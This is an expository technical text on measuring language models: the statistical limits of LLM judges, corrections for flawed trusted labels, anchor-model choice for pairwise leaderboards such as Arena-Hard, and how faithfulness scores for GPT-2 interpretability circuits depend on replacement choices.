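Evaluators most want help with new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no unbiased correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

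If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge makes 10 mistakes in grading the answers, the best case for the evaluator is that the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. The 80 accepted answers are then all correct, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Before the judge's verdicts, the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After them, only the rejected fifth is uncertain, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each trusted label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without a judge. If the model and the judge both made fewer mistakes, this number would approach 2 from below. If the judge accepted some of the wrong answers, it would be lower.

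More generally, the judge can multiply the value of each trusted label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model is correct.

The theorem covers right-or-wrong verdicts and trusted labels chosen uniformly at random. For judges that give probabilities, the team proved a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, that limit rises from 2 to 4. Here, the judge's accuracy is how often its verdicts are right, not how often it could answer the questions itself. A judge can therefore exceed the limit on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

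Measured savings were usually smaller. The team calculated the best possible multiplier for models on MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the judge, and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The multiplier exceeded 2 only when the stronger judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and was often well below 2 on MMLU. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the multiplier also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was 5 points lower than the judge's. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

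The limit assumes that the evaluator checks accepted and rejected answers at the same rate. In the example, checking mostly rejected answers would be more efficient, because all the uncertainty is there. Dorner and colleagues tested a related approach that divides the items into groups. They found that for the strongest models, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

A judge's scores can need correction even when its agreement with the true verdicts is high. If it agrees with them at rate r, its score for a model can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two models' scores must therefore differ by more than 2(1 − r) to guarantee their order, which is the same as the worst-case limit for a flawed answer key. A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator uses a judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the key, and 80 of them are right. One model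 gets those 80 questions right and five of the other 20, so it matches the key on 95 questions. A better model gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20, so it matches the key on 85.

### Constraining the judge's error rates

Another approach, maximum likelihood, estimates the model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates together by choosing the values that make all the observed labels most probable. This is as precise as PPI++ when there is plenty of data, but it can give implausible error rates when there are few trusted labels.

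*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the trusted labels support. For example, if the judge accepted 18 of 20 truly correct answers, the method would require its sensitivity to be between about 0.78 and 0.94. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less variable, and the estimate is better overall as long as the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance. More data shrinks the variance but not the bias from a wrong range, so the method is most useful when trusted labels are scarce.

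The team tested it by estimating the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by about 23% on the toxic-comment task and more than 30% on the Alpaca-7B task. Getting a 30% reduction by adding trusted labels instead would take about 43% more of them. These are the best results, and they mostly come from tests with few labels. The grouped version did worse than some alternatives when the ranges were very wide.

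The analysis also shows that, for a model that rarely fails, it matters more to know how often the judge flags safe responses than how often it flags unsafe ones. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, a small error in the estimated flag rate for safe responses causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the rate for unsafe ones.

### If the trusted set is wrong

All of these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, for example, assume that people don't disagree about the labels, or that some rule has settled their disagreements. But people mislabel items too, and the third pass over the personal-information labels missed many of the annotators' disagreements.

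In prediction-powered inference, the average error of the trusted labels shifts the estimate by the same amount. In the example above, the trusted mean was 0.70 and the estimate was 0.68. If five of every 100 trusted answers were wrong but labeled "correct", the true share in the trusted set would be 0.65, and the estimate should have been 0.63. The judge's two means would be the same either way, so they can't be used to detect or offset the mistake. If another five of every 100 were correct but labeled "wrong", the two errors would cancel out and only add noise.

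People's labeling errors often don't cancel out. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that human judgment and effort give these errors a structure, so they aren't simply random. In the medical imaging study, for example, unaided readers scored 18 points lower against the dataset's labels than against the independent reference. If an evaluator used the dataset's labels as the trusted set, the corrected score would still include the whole difference.

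Wrong trusted labels distort the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the trusted set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, but five of the wrong ones are labeled "correct". For the judge in the first example, the measured sensitivity falls from 90% to about 87%, and the corrected estimate rises from 83.3% to 87.5%. If the human labelers and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge also looks more accurate than it is.

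Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the trusted labels. With 200 trusted labels and a margin of ±4.3 points, an average labeling error of two points may not matter much. With 5,000, the margin would shrink to about ±0.9 points, and the interval would usually miss the true value. At that point, rechecking the existing labels is better than collecting more. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that works with imperfect labels but needs several annotations.

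### Estimation without trusted labels

One can sometimes estimate judges' error rates without any trusted labels. Suppose three judges each accept or reject every answer. The shares of the eight possible verdict patterns add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the model's accuracy and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judges' errors are independent given the truth, the seven numbers determine the unknowns. Two judges then agree more often than chance only because both verdicts depend on the truth, so the agreement within each pair shows how accurate the judges are.

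Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The data would look the same if "correct" and "incorrect" were swapped throughout, so the method has to assume that most judges are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to LLM judges, chooses between these two interpretations by comparing the result with the majority vote. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) also uses three or more imperfect labels per item, from people or models, to correct later statistical analyses.

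In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two populations and the condition is more common in one than in the other. Each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns, which are the rate of the condition in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. An evaluator could apply this method by having two judges grade the answers of a strong model and a weak one. But the method also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for both models, and in Fiedler's biology test they weren't.

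The requirement that errors be independent is even harder for language models to meet. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists what these models share, including training text, benchmarks, synthetic data, alignment methods, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Even judges with nothing in common would tend to fail together on hard items.

The Dawid-Skene method treats agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy, so it overrates judges that share errors. Given three copies of the judge in the first example that always give the same verdicts, the method would estimate that all three are perfect and that the model's accuracy is 80%, their shared pass rate, although it is really 83.3%. Without any assumption about how errors are related, verdicts alone can't rule out any level of accuracy, because every judge could be wrong on any answer.

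*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine LLM judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

which gives 2.18 votes for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Over half of these mistakes were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise warns that LLM judges depend on one another in ways that the classical methods don't assume. An evaluator who wants to measure this dependence needs at least some trusted labels, because shared errors and correct verdicts both look like agreement.

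## What happens when the reference is another model's output?

Evaluators use anchor models on open-ended tasks because comparing every model with every other gets expensive. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, but with one anchor, each other model needs only one set of comparisons. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset covers 72 models and 500 prompts. Comparing each model with the anchor takes 36,000 comparisons, while comparing all 2,556 pairs would take 1,278,000.

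The prompts come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and used GPT-4 Turbo to select 500 difficult ones. The anchor is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer, then rates the model's response against the anchor's on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the responses, because judges tend to favour one position. Evaluating a model costs about $20. AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, uses GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, and an earlier design in the *Chatbot Arena* paper (2024) used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

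Even a wrong answer from the anchor can help rank the other models. If the anchor gets a math problem wrong, models that solve it will beat the anchor, and models that fail may tie with the anchor. If every other model solves the problem, they all beat the anchor and the prompt doesn't help rank them.

### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

A model's win rate against the anchor is its share of wins, with each tie counting as half a win. If model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with the anchor and model B wins 60, A ranks above B, even though the judge never compared them directly.

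The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, predicts how such a comparison would go. It gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

A's odds against the anchor are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, and B's are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives A odds of 2 to 1 against B, so A should beat B 67% of the time. If the anchor's strength is set to zero, A's is ln 3 = 1.10 and B's is ln 1.5 = 0.41. Zero is a convention because, as *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) notes, only differences in strength affect the outcome.

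With a single anchor, Bradley-Terry ranks the other models in the same order as their win rates. It is more useful when models have faced different opponents, since a 60% win rate against a strong model is better than the same rate against a weak one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which Bradley-Terry and simple win counts did almost equally well when every pair was compared, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when some pairs were missing.

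### Twenty-two anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult queries, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing prompts. Five language models acted as judges. Each judge also compared all 231 pairs of models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each judge's comparisons and used the resulting ranking as the standard for evaluating the anchors.

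With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Kendall's tau between its ranking and the all-pairs ranking was 0.957, so only five of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, was almost as bad at 0.827. The average tau across anchors was 0.901, so most choices worked fairly well. But the worst anchors were very strong or very weak models, which evaluators often choose.

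The team also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025. The table shows the best anchor on each measure, which varied by judge. It also shows o3, which was the worst anchor on both measures with every judge.

| Judge | All-pairs tau, best anchor | All-pairs tau, o3 | Human tau, best anchor | Human tau, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
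| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

(These values come from the paper's detailed tables. Its text and summary table give somewhat different ranges.)

The all-pairs ranking also comes from an LLM judge, so it can be wrong about which model is better. Its tau with the human ranking was only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge it was 0.495, and six of the single anchors had a higher tau with the human ranking. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor when measured against the all-pairs ranking but the second-best when measured against the human one. A high all-pairs tau therefore means that an anchor closely reproduces the judge's ranking, which may differ from the human one. Some of the disagreement with people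 may also come from the prompts, since Arena voters write their own and Arena-Hard selects difficult ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in how well their all-pairs rankings matched the human ranking, while the best and worst anchors differed by 0.16 to 0.30. But they compared 22 anchors and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number of options.

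### Prompts that rank nobody

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Each of those prompts adds a loss to every other model's record, so only the other 250 or so affect how they rank by win rate. A very weak anchor has the opposite problem, because nearly every model beats it.

The paper measures this with informativeness, the share of cases, across all prompts and all pairs of models, in which the two models get different verdicts against the anchor. Suppose four models are compared with the anchor on one prompt, which gives six pairs of models. If two models win and two lose, four of the six pairs have different verdicts. If only one wins, three pairs differ, and if all four lose, no pairs differ. With many models and no ties, at most about half of the pairs can differ, even if the anchor is exactly in the middle.

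The judges chose from five verdicts, ranging from a clear loss to a clear win, so two models that both lost could still get different verdicts if one lost more narrowly. This helps explain why o3's informativeness was as high as 45%. The highest value was 61%, for o3 Mini. Anchors with higher informativeness generally matched the all-pairs ranking better (R² = 0.59).

Low informativeness makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose that whenever two models get different verdicts, the better one does better 55% of the time, which is a 5-point edge over chance. A sign test counts how often each model does better and ignores prompts on which they get the same verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting this edge at the 5% significance level, the test needs 617 informative prompts. If only 45% of prompts are informative, as with o3, the benchmark needs

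617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,372 prompts,

or almost twice as many as Arena-Hard has. Even with o3 Mini it needs 1,012. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs about 930 at an informativeness of 54%, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. For a 10-point edge, 341 prompts are enough even with o3.

Lost prompts may not fully explain o3's poor results. By the same calculation, 750 prompts are enough to detect an edge of about 6.7 points with o3, not much more than the 5.8 points with o3 Mini. Adding prompts also didn't close the gap. As the team increased the number from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking caught up with that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts, but o3's stayed far below. Perhaps the prompts on which models can beat o3 are unusual. If many of them were creative writing prompts, for example, using o3 as the anchor would mostly rank the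 models on creative writing.

An earlier study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also found that strong anchors do badly. It used each of 18 models as the anchor, and with most of the strong judges, a stronger anchor gave a worse match with the Arena ranking. It didn't report that weak anchors were also bad, possibly because all 18 models ranked fairly high on the Arena. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the worst anchor was the old and weak Falcon 40B, with an all-pairs tau of 0.600. The best two scored 0.964, while two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's usual anchor, scored 0.891 and 0.782.

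Gao and colleagues also found that automatic rankings are much less reliable for models of similar strength. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval responses, tau fell by 25 points when they counted only pairs of models within about 40 Arena rating points of each other. A 40-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56%, close to the 5-point edge in the example above.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

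Ranking models by their results against an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, the preferences form a cycle.

A sensible judge can have circular preferences. Suppose it compares letters of condolence on warmth, brevity and detail, and prefers the letter that is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the letters rank A, B, C for warmth, B, C, A for brevity, and C, A, B for detail. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With A as the anchor, the overall ranking is C, A, B. With B as the anchor, it is A, B, C, and with C as the anchor, it is B, C, A.

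In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem on AlpacaEval, using four sets of three models. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, its preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was 21% to 23%.

When they averaged over all the prompts and compared 20 models, they found no cycles with GPT-4 Turbo, but the rankings still depended on the anchor. Only 20% of the models had the same rank with all 20 anchors. Between two anchors, 61% of the models had the same rank on average.

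This can happen because win rates can be inconsistent in size without forming a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry would therefore predict that GPT-4 Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The two OpenAI models are tied when GPT-4o is the anchor, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by four points when Claude 3 Opus is the anchor.

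The 20% figure may overstate the problem. If one model moves from last place to first, every other model's rank changes too. Similar models can also swap places by chance, since a win rate based on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

Many non-transitive preferences come from the order in which the judge sees the responses. Xu and colleagues found more of them on prompts where swapping the order changed the judge's preference, though GPT-4 Turbo also had some on prompts where it didn't. Asking the judge to reason before choosing reduced the effect of order but made non-transitive preferences more common. Allowing ties increased both.

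*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests that non-transitive preferences are often a sign of indecision. Its judges compared texts by reading difficulty. In most non-transitive cases, the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but could separate A from C, which isn't a cycle. The small model Gemma-3-4B had far more non-transitive preferences than GPT-5.4-nano, but its overall ranking was not significantly further from the human labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites other studies that found cycles, and proposes combining several judges, weighted by their estimated reliability.

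### What the alternatives cost

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on one anchor by using several, by comparing every pair of models, or by choosing each model's opponents as results come in. Xu and colleagues' proposed method, SWIM, takes the last approach and matches a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. It needs about log₂ M opponents to place a model on a leaderboard of M models. The table gives the number of comparisons on 750 prompts, before doubling to run each comparison in both answer orders.

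| Method | Ranking 22 models | Adding one more |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 15,750 | 750 |
| Three anchors | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| SWIM | about 59,000 | 3,750 |
| All pairs | 173,250 | 16,500 |

Choosing a better anchor requires no extra comparisons, so it makes sense to do that first. In the 22-model study, a randomly chosen anchor had an average all-pairs tau of about 0.9, compared with 0.82 for o3. Adding anchors raises tau further and makes the result depend less on any one anchor. But Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, using more prompts works better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

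Comparing all pairs of models can bring a small improvement. For the 20 AlpacaEval models, it raised tau with the Arena ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. This put four more of the 190 pairs in the same order as the Arena, but required ten times as many comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that most strong judges did about as well when they compared each model only with GPT-4-0314 as when they compared all pairs.

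Adaptive matching gets most of the benefit of comparing all pairs with fewer comparisons. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, SWIM did almost as well as all pairs. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on therapeutic skill, matches models with similar records over four rounds and reports rankings similar to those from all pairs at about half the cost. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) likewise spends most of its comparisons on models ranked next to each other. However, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs compared most often have more influence on the result. Non-transitive preferences don't fit that model, so unless the evaluator corrects for this, the ranking depends partly on how the method chose opponents.

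Some evaluations don't need an outside anchor. Comparing three models with one another takes three sets of comparisons, the same as comparing each with a fourth. If researchers only want to know whether a new method improves on an old one, they can compare the two directly. For a full leaderboard, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a middling anchor and running a small trial to check how informative it is. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to place the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors. A middling anchor falls behind as the leaderboard's other models improve, so researchers then need to replace it with a stronger one.

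None of these methods removes a bias that the judge applies in every comparison, such as the preference LLM judges often show for longer answers. When Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tau with the Arena ranking rose from 0.632 to 0.821 with AlpacaEval's usual anchor, and from 0.684 to 0.863 with all pairs. Adjusting for length raised tau about four times as much as comparing all pairs did.

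## Can a model's own output be the reference for explaining its internals?

Evaluators use an anchor model to compare whole models. To explain how a single model works, researchers compare parts of it with the whole, using the intact model's own output as the reference. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this to find which parts of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, produce its answers on a task called indirect object identification. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

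### Activations, circuits and patching

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block that processes each token separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular prompt. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

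In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, save a head's activation, and insert it while the model processes another prompt. Suppose the first prompt is about Gary, Nora and Naomi, and the second is the one about Mary and John. If the inserted activation makes the model much less likely to answer "Mary", then the answer depended on information from that head.

Using a version of this method, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads and checked whether the model still preferred "Mary".

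They measured the preference by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 in the intact model. On a single prompt, a difference that large makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With only the circuit's heads working normally, the average fell to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original preference.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

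As in the "Sydney" example, a circuit should match the intact model even where the model is wrong. A circuit with a logit difference of 5 would do the task better than GPT-2 small but would be a worse account of how GPT-2 small does it. The intact model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 0.7% of the prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name ("Mary had a good day"), that share rose to 23%.

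*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports many more mistakes, with GPT-2 small getting only 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. The two figures may measure different things, because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while the model can also prefer another word, such as "the".

An average can hide a failure to reproduce rare mistakes. If the model picks the wrong name on 0.7% of prompts, a circuit that always picks the right one agrees with the model 99.3% of the time but reproduces none of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in four circuits for the task, which kept 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit that researchers had found by hand recovered 95.6% of the average logit difference but only 15.2% of the errors.

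Other circuits were better at reproducing the model's errors. When completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices. Researchers therefore need to report agreement on errors separately and use enough prompts to include a reasonable number of errors.

### Faithfulness as a distance

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the intact model's output when the rest of the model is replaced. One way to measure it is to compare all the probabilities that the two assign to the next token. If the intact model gives a token probability p and the circuit gives it q, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

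KL = Σ p × ln(p / q),

summed over all tokens. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Faithfulness is the average KL divergence over many prompts with a minus sign in front, so higher is better and zero is perfect.

Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, and the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 60% has a KL divergence of 0.09, while one that gives "Mary" 95% has a divergence of 0.14. The first circuit is more faithful even though the second gives the right answer a higher probability.

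Readers can't judge a circuit from a divergence of 0.09 alone, because the scale has no natural point that marks a circuit as bad. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 circuits did better than every random set, though this is a fairly easy test to pass.

### Faithfulness as a recovered share

The other common formula puts a bad circuit at 0 and a perfect one at 1:

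faithfulness = (circuit's score − emptied model's score) / (full model's score − emptied model's score).

The score is usually something like the logit difference. The emptied model is the model with every component replaced. The result therefore depends on two references, the full model and the emptied model. In the table, the full model's score stays at 3.56 and the circuit's at 3.10, while the emptied model's score varies across invented values.

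| Emptied model's score | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| −1 | 90% |
| 0 | 87% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 71% |

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the circuit's score divided by the full model's score, which assumes that the emptied model scores zero. This is reasonable if the replacement removes every trace of which name occurs twice. A different replacement might leave some preference for one name, which would change the emptied model's score and therefore the recovered share.

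The emptied model should also match the way researchers test the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) studies individual neurons that help models do arithmetic. It replaces all the attention heads and neurons in its emptied model, but leaves the attention heads and the earlier layers running when it tests a circuit. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero.

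*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula and adds a reverse test that replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the score should fall to the emptied model's level. Faithfulness can't establish this because a model may have two copies of the same mechanism. Either copy alone would be perfectly faithful, but removing one would leave the other working.

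GPT-2 small has redundant attention heads. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. The team still judged the simpler circuit to be a worse explanation, because it lost far more of its performance than the model did when they removed the same heads from both.

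So a faithfulness score can't pick out a single circuit as the explanation. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) make this argument in general and add that researchers comparing two circuits can get different answers depending on which parts they count.

### What to put in place of a component

Both formulas require a replacement value for everything outside the circuit. The simplest choice is zero, but a component's normal output may never be close to it. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the right name comes first in the sentence and 9 when it comes second. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the names, but later components may rely on receiving roughly 10. Replacing the head's output with zero removes the information and gives those components an input they never normally get.

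Mean replacement would use 10, the average over a set of prompts. It removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts determines what gets removed. The average may also be a value that no real prompt produces. Every prompt in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, so that a token's grammatical role stayed the same.

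Resampling uses the head's activation from one other prompt, so in the example it would insert 9 or 11. The model really produces each of these values, but the inserted value may conflict with the rest of the current prompt. The choice of the other prompt matters too. Sheng and Fu note that swapping the two names and changing the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it assumes |
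|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component puts out | Zero is a neutral value for later components |
| Mean | Whatever varies across a chosen set of prompts | Later components respond normally to an average |
| Resampled | Whatever differs between two prompts | Activations from one prompt don't disrupt the processing of another |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two more options: adding random noise to the input and using whichever constant reduces the model's performance least.

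Methods that assign credit to parts of the input require the same choice. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains the difference between the model's output on an input and its output on a baseline input. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image. A pixel that is black in the photograph then gets no credit, even if its blackness identifies the object.

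### How far the 87% moves

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much these choices affect the indirect-object circuit's score. Replacing individual connections between components instead of whole heads raised the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean replacement, although the difference for individual connections could have been due to chance. Replacing activations at every token, rather than only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered the score.

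Depending on the combination of choices, the score could be above 100%, meaning the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the intact model does, or below 0%, meaning it ranks the wrong name higher. The variant closest to the original claim, which used particular connections at particular tokens, had a median score well above 100%. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed had each used a different combination.

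The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues computed percentages for individual prompts, a few were in the tens of thousands.

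Another experiment used a tiny model with a planted mechanism. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information later components use from one of its connections is the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves this information, but essential under zero replacement, which destroys it.

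Each result is right for a different question. The connection belongs in the circuit if the explanation should cover how the model tracks positions, but not if it should take positions as given. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. For the Mary and John prompts, they suggest zero replacement if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean replacement if it should explain only which name the model outputs.

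Some recent work tests this dependence directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* runs its main experiments with zeros, then repeats them with averages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how their effect changes with the kind of intervention.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

If better circuits always scored higher than worse ones, it wouldn't matter much that the scores themselves moved. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether they do. They used four tasks with published circuits:

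- indirect object identification
- "Greater-Than", where the model completes a range of years and the second year has to be later than the first
- completing Python documentation
- predicting the letters of an acronym

They added ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with planted mechanisms.

The team gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence on 100 validation prompts. Held-out agreement was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the intact model's, including its mistakes. The team tried resampling, mean and zero replacement for faithfulness, but always used resampling for held-out agreement, with activations from three other prompts in turn. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower held-out agreement. They compared only circuits of the same size, so none could score higher by keeping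 more of the model.

In the first experiment, the team swapped components of the known circuits for others without using a search algorithm, changing anywhere from a single component to 75% of them. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two edited circuits. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in held-out agreement, in percentage points, when it misranked them.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
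|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero replacement on Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked more than half of the circuit pairs. On the ten InterpBench tasks, the misranking rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling and reached 70% with zero replacement. Neither mean nor zero replacement was consistently better. When the team compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs with mean replacement but only 3.9% with zero replacement.

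The second experiment used circuits from four search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EAP-IG does so from integrated gradients. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The team ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same method and task. The table covers the four language-model tasks.

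| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

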